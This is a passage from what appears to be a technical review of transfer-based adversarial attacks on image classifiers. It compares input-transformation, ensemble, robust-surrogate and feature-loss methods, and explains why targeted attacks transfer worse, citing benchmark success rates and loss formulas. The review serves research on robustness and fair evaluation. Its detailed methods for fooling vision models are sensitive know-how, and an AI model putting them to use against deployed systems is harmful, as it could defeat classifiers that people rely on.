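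In the same paper, Liang and colleagues also tested a simpler version of their attack that used only plain shifts, still with 20 copies. It averaged 73.6%, only 2.4 points below SIA. The momentum attack with no transformation averaged 49.5%, so averaging over plain shifts adds 24.1 points, compared with 33.4 for the full perspective attack. More elaborate geometry does help, but most of the improvement is available from plain shifts, which anyone might have tried in 2018.

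Mixing different kinds of transformation helps modestly when the total stays at 20 copies. Adding SID to the perspective attack raised its average from 82.9% to 85.5%. Adding SIA and BSR as well gave 85.2%, no further gain. *The Ultimate Combo* (Yun, Weingarten and colleagues, 2023) had already studied 46 augmentations and how to compose them. In other results from the same period, combining more types usually made an attack stronger, with a few exceptions.

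A run of OPS with T steps takes T × (Nₚ × Nₑ + 1) gradients, or 260 at the default of ten steps, five operators and five noise patterns. Guo and colleagues measured the effect of more computation by increasing the numbers of operators and noise patterns together, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and ViT as the target. The success rate was 58.7% with 260 gradients, 71.2% with 1,010, 75.3% with 4,010 and 76.3% with 9,010. The first, roughly fourfold increase in computation gained 12.5 points, and a further ninefold increase gained only 5.1.

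OPS's default setting gives the most informative comparison with earlier attacks. In the same test, SIA and BSR reached 42.5% and 41.1% with about 200 gradients over ten steps. OPS scored about 16 points higher with only 30% more gradients. More copies would probably not have closed that gap, because SIA's success on a vision transformer levelled off near 52% in tests by Liu, Ye and colleagues. So part of OPS's advantage is real, but its default setting beat DeCoWA, which scored 56.1%, by only 2.6 points.

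The amount of computation behind OPS's 91.2% in the benchmark is harder to determine because Wang and colleagues give the detailed settings of each attack only in their published code. Liang and colleagues used 200 copies per step, eight times the default of 25 in the original paper. The benchmark's success rate for OPS on ViT, 90.6%, is far above the 76.3% that Guo and colleagues reached with 9,010 gradients, although they used a different surrogate.

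OPS's lead over L2T varies just as much between studies. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ViT as the target, it is 27.4 points in Wang and colleagues' results and 5.9 in Liang and colleagues'. Both studies used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, ten steps and the same budget, but they used different image sizes (224 and 299 pixels square) and slightly different step sizes. Their settings for OPS may also have differed. OPS's place at the top looks secure, but the size of its lead seems uncertain until someone explains the discrepancy.

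Computing more gradients does not make up for a poor transformation. MaskBlock hides one block of the image at a time and adds up the gradients from all the masked versions. Its average in the benchmark is still 7.8 points below that of DI, which uses one random draw per step.

### DI with the same number of copies

If copies account for much of the improvement, DI should do much better with more of them. Zhao and colleagues tested this by giving DI, TI, SI, Admix and VT (which averages over random noise) the same number of copies. In one comparison, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target, VT with 20 copies succeeded on 68.62% of images, compared with 65.38% for DI with one copy and 76.46% for DI with 20. The extra copies raised DI's success rate by 11 points, more than three times VT's lead over DI with one copy.

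Zhao and colleagues conclude that DI outperforms all four later methods in a fair comparison, which casts doubt on several years of reported progress. They also note that the paper introducing TI never compared it directly with DI, although both transform the input, and they find TI consistently worse. But the newest methods in their comparison date from 2021, so it does not cover SSA, the block-wise attacks, DeCoWA, L2T or OPS.

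The benchmark allows a partial comparison of multi-copy DI with those later attacks because it includes DEM, which averages gradients over several DI-style copies with different resizing factors. DEM scores 68.1% over the 13 models, 18.5 points more than DI and 11.5 more than Admix. On the seven standard targets it averages 76.4%, slightly above SSA at 75.6%, so much of SSA's apparent gain over DI could come from averaging more copies. BSR (84.5%), DeCoWA and L2T are all clearly better than DEM on these targets. Their lead over DI probably does not come only from using more copies, although L2T in particular may use far more than DEM.

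Guo and colleagues found something similar when they plotted success on ViT against running time. DI and DEM both did better than OPS would have done in the same time. Guo and colleagues attribute this to most of the operators in OPS being less effective than DI's resizing and padding, so a small random draw may miss the good one. OPS can reach a higher success rate, but it needs more computation to do so. For an attacker who can compute only a few gradients per image, DI, which dates from 2018, may still be the better choice.

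### Why the two evaluations disagree about TI and Admix

In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, Admix beats DI by 7.0 points and TI trails DI by 10.8. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, DI and TI do best and Admix does very poorly. Both results can be correct because the benchmark mostly compares attacks as originally published, while Zhao and colleagues give every transformation the same number of input copies.

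Admix differs from DI mainly in the number of copies it uses, since its published settings take 15 times as many gradients. When both methods use the same number of copies, this advantage disappears and only the transformations differ. Admix mostly produces darker versions of the same picture, while DI produces a new size and position with nearly every draw.

TI is different because its standard version makes no copies and instead approximates the effect of shifts by blurring one gradient with a kernel. Averaging over 20 copies requires the copies to differ, so TI in the equal-copies comparison presumably used images that had really been shifted. The two evaluations may therefore have tested different attacks under the same name. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, kernel-based TI averaged 55.3%, while 20 copies with real shifts averaged 73.6%. This comparison does not isolate the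 effect of the approximation, because the real shifts were up to about 90 pixels in each direction and TI's kernel represents shifts of only a few pixels.

The two evaluations also use different base attacks. Wang and colleagues add the transformations to MI-FGSM, whose momentum already gives a one-copy method such as DI some of the benefit of extra copies. Zhao and colleagues use PGD, which has no momentum, so extra copies should matter more there. The benchmark's ten-step limit probably also weakens DI, since attacks that transform the input converge slowly. Neither evaluation varies these factors one at a time, so the exact contribution of each is unknown.

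TI's ranking also depends on which models are attacked. On the benchmark's five defences, TI averages 37.7%, compared with 31.5% for the momentum attack alone. On the seven standard networks, it is 3.2 points worse than the momentum attack. Dong and colleagues designed TI mainly for defended models, so an average over standard networks doesn't measure how well it does its intended job.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

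Equalising the total number of gradient computations is not enough to make a comparison between attacks fair. In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran I-FGSM with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the target, and the success rate fell from 37.1% after two iterations to 15.5% after twenty. A new attack that reached 30% would therefore be worse than the two-iteration baseline but nearly twice as good as the twenty-iteration one. Tao and colleagues attribute the decline partly to step sizes that do not shrink as the attack proceeds, which makes the image overshoot or oscillate.

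Two steps with ten copies each and twenty steps with one copy each therefore take the same amount of computation, but the resulting perturbations may transfer very differently. The best comparison would extend the curves that Zhao and colleagues recommend to cover copies as well as iterations, and report each method's best result for a given total. Running time and memory are also worth reporting, because some transformations take much longer to apply than others. SID takes 65% longer than the perspective attack with the same number of copies and steps.

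The perturbations should also be similar in actual size, which a shared limit does not guarantee. Guo and colleagues had this problem when they applied OPS to classifiers of three-dimensional shapes represented as point clouds. The usual limit on how far a point could move was 0.18, but earlier attacks had moved points by only 0.06 to 0.17. With the full 0.18, OPS fooled one target, PointConv, on 97.5% of shapes. When they restricted OPS to 0.06, the smallest amount used by any earlier attack, its success rate fell to 76.8%. That was still the best result on PointConv, but the lead was far smaller than at 0.18.

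Tuning is harder to equalise. Liang and colleagues chose the range of corner movements, the mixture of free corners and the partner method SID by comparing average success on the same eight target models that appear in their main results, although they used no gradients from those models. A stricter test would tune an attack on one set of targets and report its success on another. The CIFAR-10 experiments come closer to this because they kept the ImageNet settings. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, both attacks were close to 100% on the standard networks, but the perspective attack beat SIA by 4.0 and 4.5 percentage points on two adversarially trained networks. This advantage on a second dataset suggests that the attack's lead does not come only from tuning.

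Measuring small differences reliably also takes more images than most studies use. Over five repeated runs, the standard deviation of the success rates for SIA, BSR, SID and the perspective attack was at most 0.81 points. This measures only the randomness in the transformations, since every run used the same 1,000 images. If the true success rate is near 50%, the choice of 1,000 images adds a standard error of about 1.6 points. Testing two attacks on the same images cancels some of this uncertainty, but the perspective attack's average lead over SID is only 0.1 to 1.0 points, depending on the surrogate, which is too small to establish which transformation is better in general. The 24-point gain from averaging over shifted copies is far too large to be explained by the choice of test images.

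## How does averaging compare and combine with other ways of raising transfer?

Random transformations change only the image that the surrogate receives. The gradient also depends on the surrogate itself, on the loss, and on the point where the attack evaluates it, and researchers have altered all of these. Gu and colleagues express most of the resulting methods as one objective:

maximise E[ J( f(T(x + δ)), y ) ] subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

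Here δ is the perturbation, and E is the average over random transformations T. Ensemble attacks replace the surrogate f with several networks, and other attacks modify a single network. Feature attacks replace J with a loss computed from the network's internal features. Attacks that search for flat maxima keep the network but favor regions where the loss changes slowly.

The table compares these approaches in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. The last column averages the published rates for the four vision transformers, because the surrogates were all convolutional networks.

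| Attack | What it changes | All 13 models (%) | Four transformers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | nothing further | 38.3 | 22.8 |
| DI | input | 49.6 | 40.5 |
| Plain ensemble | four surrogates | 66.8 | 54.4 |
| PGN | search for flat maxima | 70.6 | 67.3 |
| BFA | loss on features | 71.6 | 73.5 |
| BSR | input | 74.0 | 77.1 |
| MBA | sampled surrogates | 74.1 | 71.0 |
| MEF | search for flat maxima | 77.5 | 81.6 |
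| DRA | fine-tuned surrogate | 86.4 | 82.0 |
| OPS | input | 91.2 | 94.8 |

The plain ensemble's 66.8% average includes rates of at least 99.4% on the four networks it attacks directly. On the transformers, the ensemble does better than DI but much worse than BSR, which uses only ResNet-50. DRA's lead over MEF nearly disappears on the transformers, so that lead comes mostly from the five defences. The table does not control for computation. The plain ensemble needs a gradient from each of four networks at every step, and DRA must fine-tune its surrogate before the attack starts.

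### Averaging over models

Liu, Chen and colleagues introduced the ensemble attack in the study that found nearly perpendicular gradients on ImageNet. It averages the probabilities from several surrogates and maximises

−log( Σₖ wₖ · pₖ(y | x′) )

where pₖ is the probability that surrogate k gives to the correct label, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. Dong and colleagues later proposed averaging the logits or the losses instead.

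The choice affects how much each surrogate contributes. Suppose two equally weighted surrogates assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to the correct label. Differentiating the formula shows that averaging probabilities gives their loss gradients weights of 80% and 20%, whereas averaging losses weights them equally. Averaging probabilities therefore puts more weight on surrogates that still give the correct label a high probability.

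Several surrogates can remove something that transformations leave in place. In the earlier toy calculation, one part of the gradient was specific to the surrogate and survived every transformation, which limited the cosine with the target's gradient to 0.71. If that part is independent from one surrogate to the next, averaging K surrogates with n transformed copies each gives

cos θ = 1 / √(1 + 1/K + 8/(K·n))

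With 20 gradients per step, one surrogate with 20 copies gives a cosine of 0.65, while four surrogates with five copies each give 0.78. As the number of copies grows without limit, the cosine approaches 0.71 for one surrogate and 0.89 for four.

Assuming independence is optimistic, because convolutional networks share traits that transformers lack. If half of the surrogate-specific part (by squared length) were common to every surrogate, averaging would never cancel that half, and the cosine could not exceed 0.82 with any number of surrogates. In the error bound by Zheng and colleagues, adding surrogates likewise shrinks the sampling term but not the discrepancy term. Adding a fifth convolutional network might therefore help less against ViT than adding a first transformer.

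More elaborate ways of combining surrogates have added little in the benchmark. AdaEA, which adjusts each surrogate's weight, averages 67.1%, 0.3 points more than the plain ensemble. SVRE, SMER and CWA fall below the plain ensemble, averaging 66.2%, 65.3% and 59.7%. These results barely support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that attacks which adapt the weights or regularise the gradients outperform the plain ensemble.

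Other methods create several surrogates from one network to avoid training each separately. Ghost Networks applies random dropout and perturbs the skip connections (43.9%). LGV continues training at a high learning rate and collects networks along the way (58.8%). More Bayesian Attack (MBA) fine-tunes the surrogate once to estimate a probability distribution over its weights, then samples networks from it.

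The benchmark lists the same four surrogates, including Inception-v3, for all the ensemble attacks. But Ghost Networks fooled Inception-v3 on only 51.6% of images, which is oddly low if it used that network's gradients. Ghost Networks, LGV and MBA may each have used only ResNet-50. If so, MBA's result is more impressive than it looks, because MBA used only variants of one architecture and still beat an ensemble of four different ones.

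### Changing the surrogate

Some attacks leave the surrogate's predictions alone and change only how the gradient passes backwards through it. Each block of a residual network such as ResNet-50 adds a correction h(z) to its input z. The skip gradient method (SGM) shrinks the correction's contribution to the gradient by a factor γ:

∂(output)/∂z = 1 + γ · ∂h/∂z

With γ = 0.5, a gradient path that passes through five corrections keeps 1/32 of its strength, but the path along the skip connections keeps all of it. LinBP instead treats ReLU as linear on the backward pass, so gradients still pass where ReLU has set negative values to zero. SGM and LinBP average 46.5% and 46.6% in the benchmark. BPA, which uses smoother derivatives for both ReLU and max-pooling, reaches 66.5%.

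The distribution relevant attack (DRA) changes the weights. It fine-tunes the surrogate to classify correctly while bringing two gradients closer together:

∇ₓ log p_model(x | y) and ∇ₓ log p_data(x | y)

The second gradient points towards images that are more typical of class y. If the two gradients match, an attack on the surrogate should make the image less typical of its class, which ought to affect other networks trained on the same kind of data. This is close to the idea that transfer depends on shared features.

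A surrogate can be useful even if it classifies poorly. Zhao and colleagues tested IAA, an attack that replaces the surrogate's ReLU with a smooth function and rescales its residual blocks. The original network classified all the clean test images correctly, but the modified one classified only 34.9% of them correctly. Yet perturbations from the modified network fooled DenseNet-121 on 99.5% of images, compared with 79.6% for the original. The modified network's outputs were also less similar to DenseNet-121's than those of any other surrogate in that comparison, so similar outputs do not guarantee useful gradients.

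### Slightly robust surrogates

Adversarial training is normally a defence, but a small amount can make a network a much better surrogate. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) used ResNet-50 surrogates trained to resist perturbations of different lengths. Their attack tried to get each of 1,000 images classified as a randomly chosen class, and it already included DI, TI and momentum. Replacing the standard surrogate with one trained to resist perturbations of length 0.1 raised targeted success from 40.0% to 78.8% on VGG-16 and from 3.9% to 33.4% on ViT.

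That is very slight robustness, since an attack that moves every value of a 224-pixel-square colour image by 16/255 has a length of about 24, roughly 240 times the 0.1 used in training. With a surrogate trained at length 1, success fell to 62.4% on VGG-16 but rose slightly to 36.0% on ViT. The best amount of robustness also depends on the attack's loss. These results come from maximising the chosen class's logit. With cross-entropy, the surrogate trained at length 1 did better than the one trained at 0.1, even on VGG-16.

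Springer and colleagues explain this by the features each network uses. In their account, a slightly robust network shares features with many standard networks, while a strongly robust one does not use the fragile features that standard networks still rely on, so an attack on it leaves those features unchanged.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, describe the effect as a trade-off between smoothness and gradient similarity. Adversarial training penalises the largest rise in loss within its training budget. Near a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero, that rise is approximately

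½ × σ × (training budget)²

where σ is the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the image. Doubling the training budget therefore quadruples the pressure to reduce curvature. In their measurements, curvature fell steeply at small training budgets and then levelled off, while the cosine between the surrogate's and the target's gradients kept falling. Transfer improves while the gain in smoothness is large, and declines once there is little smoothness left to gain.

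They also prove a lower bound on the probability of transfer from a single surrogate, which has the form

C − k · √(1 − S)

S is the lowest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients over the data, and a smoother surrogate raises the bound. Because S is a minimum, one image with badly aligned gradients can make the bound very loose. Gradient alignment and surrogate smoothness are worth measuring, but the bound is unlikely to predict a success rate.

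Zhang and colleagues suggest that similarity falls because adversarial training exposes the surrogate to images unlike the target's training data. They tested this by training surrogates with ordinary data augmentation, which also shifts the data, and found that both gradient similarity and transfer fell. On CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8/255, perturbations made on a standard ResNet-18 surrogate fooled VGG-16 on 71.4% of images. Training the surrogate with mild mixup lowered this to 49.1%, and mild CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, lowered it to 37.6%.

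This finding is compatible with the success of augmentation inside an attack, because averaging over transformations leaves the surrogate's weights unchanged, while training on altered images changes which patterns the surrogate learns. The analogy between transformations and data augmentation therefore doesn't apply to training the surrogate.

Zhao and colleagues found that transfer depends heavily on how robust the surrogate is. They ran the same PGD attack, with a budget of 16/255, on three versions of ResNet-50, including a slightly robust one trained to withstand changes of length 0.1 and a strongly robust one trained to withstand changes of 8/255 to every pixel value.

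| Surrogate | DenseNet-121 (%) | VGG-19 (%) | Inception-v3 (%) | ViT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.6 | 72.7 | 43.6 | 21.2 |
| Slightly robust | 99.1 | 96.7 | 89.2 | 63.1 |
| Strongly robust | 77.7 | 68.7 | 81.1 | 73.3 |

The strongly robust surrogate is slightly worse than the standard one on DenseNet-121 and VGG-19, but far better on Inception-v3 and the best of the three on ViT. So whether robust surrogates transfer better depends on the target, and also on the attack budget. At 8/255, the budget the strongly robust surrogate was trained to resist, its attacks succeeded on DenseNet-121 22.7% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the standard surrogate and 92.9% for the slightly robust one.

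Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) make a broader claim in *Defense That Attacks*, warning that robust models could give attackers better surrogates. They adversarially trained 36 architectures and used four of them as surrogates in transfer tests, each in a standard and a robust version, with a budget of 16/255. On standard targets, robust surrogates lowered average accuracy to 26.58%, compared with 32.88% for standard surrogates. On robust targets, average accuracy fell to 13.16% with robust surrogates and 48.09% with standard ones.

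The advantage is therefore large against other robust models but only about six points against ordinary targets. Awad and colleagues used an attack that, much like SI, sums gradients over 20 brightness levels between a black image and the original. The attack thus already included a form of averaging when they measured the gain from robust surrogates, as in the experiments by Springer and colleagues.

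### Losses on intermediate features

Final-layer outputs can be specific to one network, whereas earlier layers tend to compute more general patterns. A feature attack is meant to disrupt those patterns. The simplest version maximises the distance between the internal responses to the clean and perturbed images, without regard to which responses matter. The activation attack (AA) instead moves the responses towards those for an image from another class, using only this feature loss, without cross-entropy loss. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, AA fooled DenseNet-121 on 61.8% of images, compared with 79.6% for PGD.

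The feature importance-aware attack (FIA) weights each response by how much it supports the correct label, and minimises

Σₖ wₖ · aₖ(x′)

where aₖ is the k-th value in the chosen layer. If one value has a weight of 2 and another has a weight of −1, the attack tries to lower the first and raise the second. FIA obtains the weights by averaging gradients over randomly masked copies of the clean image, so random transformations help here as well, this time to identify which features matter. BFA computes its weights from images produced during an iterative attack, with the aim of suppressing features specific to the surrogate and strengthening those that other models use.

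The choice of layer makes a large difference. Zhao and colleagues found that a middle layer of ResNet-50 always worked best and that the last layer worked much worse. With that middle layer and 50 steps, FIA fooled ViT on 61.8% of images. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which uses ten steps, it fooled ViT on only 12.6%. The two studies also used different test images and may have used different layers, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the number of steps. FIA's low benchmark average of 38.6% is therefore weak evidence against feature losses in general.

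### Searching for flat maxima

An attack can also seek an image around which the surrogate's loss stays high, on the hypothesis that flatter maxima transfer better. One way is to subtract a penalty for steepness from the loss:

J(x′, y) − λ · ‖∇ₓJ(x′, y)‖

The penalty's gradient involves second derivatives, which are expensive to compute for a large network. PGN approximates them from the difference between gradients at nearby points. If g is the gradient at the current image and g* is the gradient a short distance r back along g, the gradient of the whole objective becomes approximately

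(1 − b) · g + b · g*, where b = λ/r

The attack in effect averages gradients from two places. MEF goes further by sampling points around the image and searching for those where the loss is least favourable to the attacker.

These methods therefore overlap with averaging over random noise, but they choose the points more deliberately. This seems to help, since variance tuning, which averages over random neighbours, scores 52.7% in the benchmark, while PGN scores 70.6% and MEF 77.5%. The comparison does not hold the number of gradients fixed, so extra computation may explain part of the difference.

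### Do the gains add up?

The toy calculation predicts that transformations and ensembles work well together, because each cancels something the other leaves. Xie and colleagues' results give some direct support, because adding DI to their attack on eight surrogates also raised success on models outside the ensemble.

Other evidence also shows that adding one method to another raises transfer further. Gu and colleagues report that combining DI, TI and SI usually works better than using one alone. Zhao and colleagues added DI or momentum to attacks from other categories and found that the ranking within each category hardly changed. But none of these results shows how much the gains overlap. Measuring the overlap requires testing neither method, each method alone, and both together. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues does not help here because it leaves out combinations of attacks from different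 categories.

Zhang and colleagues report results for all four conditions for two ways of training the surrogate. Jacobian regularisation (JR) penalises outputs that change quickly with the image. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) favours weights that still work well after small changes. In their measurements, regularising the response to the input improved smoothness most, and SAM increased gradient similarity most, so the two should complement each other.

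The last column below gives a calculated success rate, which assumes that each method removes the same fraction of failures with or without the other. The attack budget is 4/255 on CIFAR-10 and 8/255 on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset and target | Neither (%) | JR (%) | SAM (%) | Both (%) | Both, if independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 54.3 | 74.2 | 76.1 | 83.1 | 86.5 |
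| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 42.3 | 65.8 | 64.3 | 70.1 | 78.8 |
| ImageNette, VGG-16 | 28.7 | 68.5 | 58.7 | 76.6 | 81.8 |
| ImageNette, DenseNet-121 | 42.7 | 87.0 | 72.8 | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| ImageNette, MobileNet-v2 | 18.3 | 67.6 | 42.3 | 73.1 | 77.1 |

The combination beats either method alone in every row, but it is always 0.2 to 8.7 points below what we would expect if the two methods' effects were independent. The ImageNette shortfalls are small relative to the variation between training runs. The overlap between the methods is clearer on CIFAR-10, especially for VGG-16, where adding JR to SAM gained only 5.8 points, compared with 23.5 for JR alone.

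Combining methods can also reduce transfer. Zhang and colleagues combined SAM with a penalty on the size of the input gradient. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 4/255, attacks using both methods fooled DenseNet-121 on 65.4% of images, compared with 88.5% for SAM alone. On ImageNette, however, the combination beat SAM alone. They also found that attacking an ensemble built around one strong surrogate may transfer less well than attacking that surrogate alone, so enlarging an ensemble does not help if the added networks are worse surrogates.

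An equally complete test of transformations with slightly robust surrogates would be more useful to an evaluator. Springer and colleagues used DI, TI and momentum throughout, so their results show that slight robustness helps an attack that already uses transformations, but not how much the transformations still contribute. They expected ensembles of slightly robust surrogates to do better still, but did not test any. Such a test should also compare how visible the perturbations are, since Zhao and colleagues note that combining more attacks makes the images less stealthy and requires more computation.

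## Why is it harder to make another model give a chosen wrong answer?

Most of the success rates so far come from untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any of the 999 wrong labels among ImageNet's 1,000. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the chosen label, and success rates are much lower. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, BSR, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, averages 84.5% over the seven standard target models when untargeted. The targeted version averages 27.0%, even though it runs for 300 iterations instead of ten.

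One reason is that the chosen class may start much further behind the correct class than the closest wrong class does. Suppose the target model gives a photograph of a cat a logit of 10 for "cat", 8 for "lynx" and 1 for "teapot". An untargeted attack has to close a gap of only 2. An attack that aims for "teapot" has to close a gap of 9, and must also lift "teapot" above "lynx". If a perturbation changes such gaps by up to 20 on the surrogate, and a quarter of that effect survives on the target, it can close a gap of up to 5, which is enough for the untargeted attack but not for the targeted one.

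Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) measured this effect in *On Success and Simplicity* by varying the chosen class's rank among the predictions for the original image. Their best attack succeeded on 83.8% of images when the chosen class ranked second, 71.0% when it ranked 500th and 52.8% when it ranked last of the 1,000.

Models also agree less about which classes lie farther from an image than about where the correct class ends. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues mapped the labels that five networks assigned on a plane through a photograph of an anemone fish. One axis was VGG-16's gradient and the other was a random perpendicular direction. The boundaries of the correct class aligned well, and just past them, along the gradient, the three ResNets gave the same wrong label, "orange". Farther out, the labels differed between networks,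 including between the ResNets. No network assigned more than 21 of the 1,000 labels on the plane, so for most classes the plane contained no targeted adversarial example.

### The first results on ImageNet

The same study was the first to test targeted transfer on large ImageNet models. Liu, Chen and colleagues took 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly and chose a target label for each that was far in meaning from the correct one. After 100 iterations of the attack on a single surrogate, the surrogate returned the target label for every image. The other networks returned it for at most 4% of images, whereas untargeted perturbations of about the same size caused errors on 61% to 95%. Enlarging the targeted perturbations did not improve transfer. One-step attacks mostly failed even on the surrogate, as one would expect if a straight line through image space crosses only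 a few classes.

Averaging over models did help. Perturbations computed on four of the networks made the fifth return the chosen label on 11% (GoogLeNet) to 46% (ResNet-50) of images, although these perturbations were about a third larger. Attacks on a held-out ResNet had an advantage, because the surrogates included two similar networks. For one image, the researchers mapped the region that each network assigned to the chosen class. On the held-out ResNet-101, this region had almost the same centre as on the four surrogates but was much smaller, so a perturbation has to be more accurate to land inside it.

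### More iterations and a different loss

After such results, targeted transfer was considered extremely difficult, and some researchers trained extra networks for each chosen class. Zhao and colleagues showed that much simpler attacks work far better than expected. They combined momentum, DI and TI, and replaced cross-entropy with the logit loss, which simply raises the chosen class's logit. They also ran the attack for 300 iterations, whereas earlier studies had typically stopped at 20 or fewer. The table gives targeted success rates, in per cent, at a budget of 16.

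| Surrogate → target | Cross-entropy, 20 iterations | Cross-entropy, 300 | Logit loss, 20 | Logit loss, 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 26.9 | 42.6 | 29.3 | 72.5 |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 17.3 | 30.4 | 24.0 | 62.7 |
| ResNet-50 → Inception-v3 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 9.4 |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 11.2 |
| Inception-v3 → ResNet-50 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 2.9 |

The loss makes only a modest difference at 20 iterations, which may be why nobody had noticed its importance. The correction holds only partly, because targeted transfer remained poor to Inception-v3 and from the two weaker surrogates, as the last three rows show.

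The 2016 attacks did not transform the image, and extra iterations alone probably would not have made them succeed, because their loss had already converged by the end of their 100 iterations. When Zhao and colleagues tested the three additions separately, DI produced substantial targeted transfer. TI made little difference, and neither did momentum, which can only steady a direction that the attack has already found. They attribute DI's success to its drawing a new size and position for the image at every step, which makes the gradients towards the chosen class more generic.

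The simple logit attack also compared well with TTP, which trains a generator network for each chosen class. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the target, TTP did slightly better, at 79.6% to 75.9%. With four ResNets and a budget of 8, the logit attack reached 92.6% and TTP 63.2%.

### Why the cross-entropy gradient fades

For a chosen class t with logit zₜ and probability pₜ, the cross-entropy loss is

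L = −log pₜ = −zₜ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

and its slope with respect to the chosen class's logit is

∂L/∂zₜ = −(1 − pₜ)

When pₜ is 0.5 the slope is −0.5, and when pₜ is 0.99 it is only −0.01. The surrogate becomes confident in the chosen class after a few iterations, so the gradient fades even though the target model may still be far from predicting that class. The logit loss, L = −zₜ, has a slope of −1 at every step.

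*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) tracked the logits of 50 images during attacks on ResNet-50. With cross-entropy loss, the chosen class's logit and its lead over the other classes rose quickly in the first few iterations and then stalled. With the logit loss, both kept growing, although the logits of other classes also rose.

Fading can't be the whole explanation, though. MI-FGSM divides each gradient by its size and then uses only the signs of the running total, so a gradient a hundred times smaller produces the same step, at least until rounding errors take over. The two losses also differ in direction. By the chain rule, the full cross-entropy gradient is

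∇ₓL = −(1 − pₜ) · ( ∇ₓzₜ − Σⱼ qⱼ · ∇ₓzⱼ )

where the sum covers the other classes and qⱼ is class j's share of the remaining probability. The part in brackets does not fade. It spends some of the budget on pushing down the classes that the surrogate currently ranks next, which may not be the target model's closest alternatives. The logit loss spends the whole budget on the chosen class.

Zhao and colleagues report a result that fits this account. Perturbations made with the Carlini–Wagner loss, which is based on the gap between the chosen class's logit and the highest other logit, transferred consistently worse than those made with the plain logit loss. Other findings conflict with it. *Logit Margin Matters* links a wider gap to better transfer, and *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) reports beating the logit loss by rescaling the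 logits. In the 2026 benchmark, the margin-based attack and the plain logit attack perform almost equally, at 14.5% and 14.8%.

### Transformations designed for targeted attacks

*Improving the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples through Object-Based Diverse Input* (2022) presents object-based diverse input (ODI), a more drastic variant of DI. At each step, ODI draws the current image on the surface of a randomly chosen 3D object, renders the object with varied lighting and viewpoints, and backpropagates through the renderer to the flat image. Athalye and colleagues had used similar rendering to make an object itself adversarial, whereas ODI uses the object only to transform the image and produces a flat adversarial image.

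*Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) borrows an idea from universal perturbations, which work on many different photographs. Its method, SU, looks for a perturbation that works on different regions of the same photograph. It takes a random crop, enlarges it, and minimises

CE(x′, t) + CE(crop(x′), t) − λ · cos( h(x′), h(crop(x′)) )

CE is the cross-entropy loss for the chosen class, h gives the surrogate's internal features, and λ weights the last term, which rewards similar features in the crop and the whole image. SU needs only two forward passes per step, and adding it to ODI gave an average gain of 6%. SU helped less with the logit loss, probably because a logit can grow without limit while the cosine in the feature term cannot exceed 1, so the logit soon outweighs the feature term.

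*Everywhere Attack* (2025) divides the whole image into small regions and pushes many of them towards the chosen class, so a target model that relies on a different part of the image from the surrogate should still detect evidence for that class. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, adding this to the logit attack raised the average success rate on three vision transformers from 8.2% to 18.3%.

The table compares these attacks with three untargeted methods that Wang and colleagues adapted to chosen classes. The comparison uses ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 300 iterations. All figures are percentages, and the third column averages the published rates for the seven standard targets.

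| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Seven standard targets | Adversarially trained target | All 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SU | 100.0 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 10.8 |
| ODI | 98.8 | 21.9 | 0.0 | 21.9 |
| BSR | 100.0 | 27.0 | 0.0 | 23.6 |
| OPS | 84.4 | 23.7 | 45.2 | 37.7 |
| Everywhere | 99.8 | 54.0 | 0.2 | 41.3 |
| L2T | 100.0 | 77.6 | 0.2 | 56.6 |

Most of SU's average comes from the surrogate. L2T, which learns its mixture of transformations during the attack, equals or beats Everywhere on every model, although Wang and colleagues describe Everywhere as the best attack on nearly all of them. L2T's average on the standard targets falls only from 85.5% untargeted to 77.6% when it has to reach a chosen class, while OPS falls from 96.5% to 23.7%. Perhaps 300 iterations give L2T time to learn which transformations work, but the benchmark does not test this.

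On the adversarially trained network, every attack except OPS has a targeted success rate close to zero. Untargeted success rates on this network start at about 40% because it misclassifies that share of images even without an attack, but it hardly ever gives an unperturbed image the chosen label by accident.

OPS seems to give up some success on the surrogate for success on defended models. The heavy noise it adds before computing gradients could really have this effect, but the figures look suspicious. OPS reaches the chosen class on only 19.7% of images on the undefended VGG-16 and on at most 34.3% on any standard target, yet scores between 36.3% and 70.0% on all five defences. Its 45.2% on the adversarially trained network is also close to that network's untargeted floor. If the five defence figures count any wrong answer as a success, OPS's overall average is far too high, and its results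 on the standard targets put it behind BSR.

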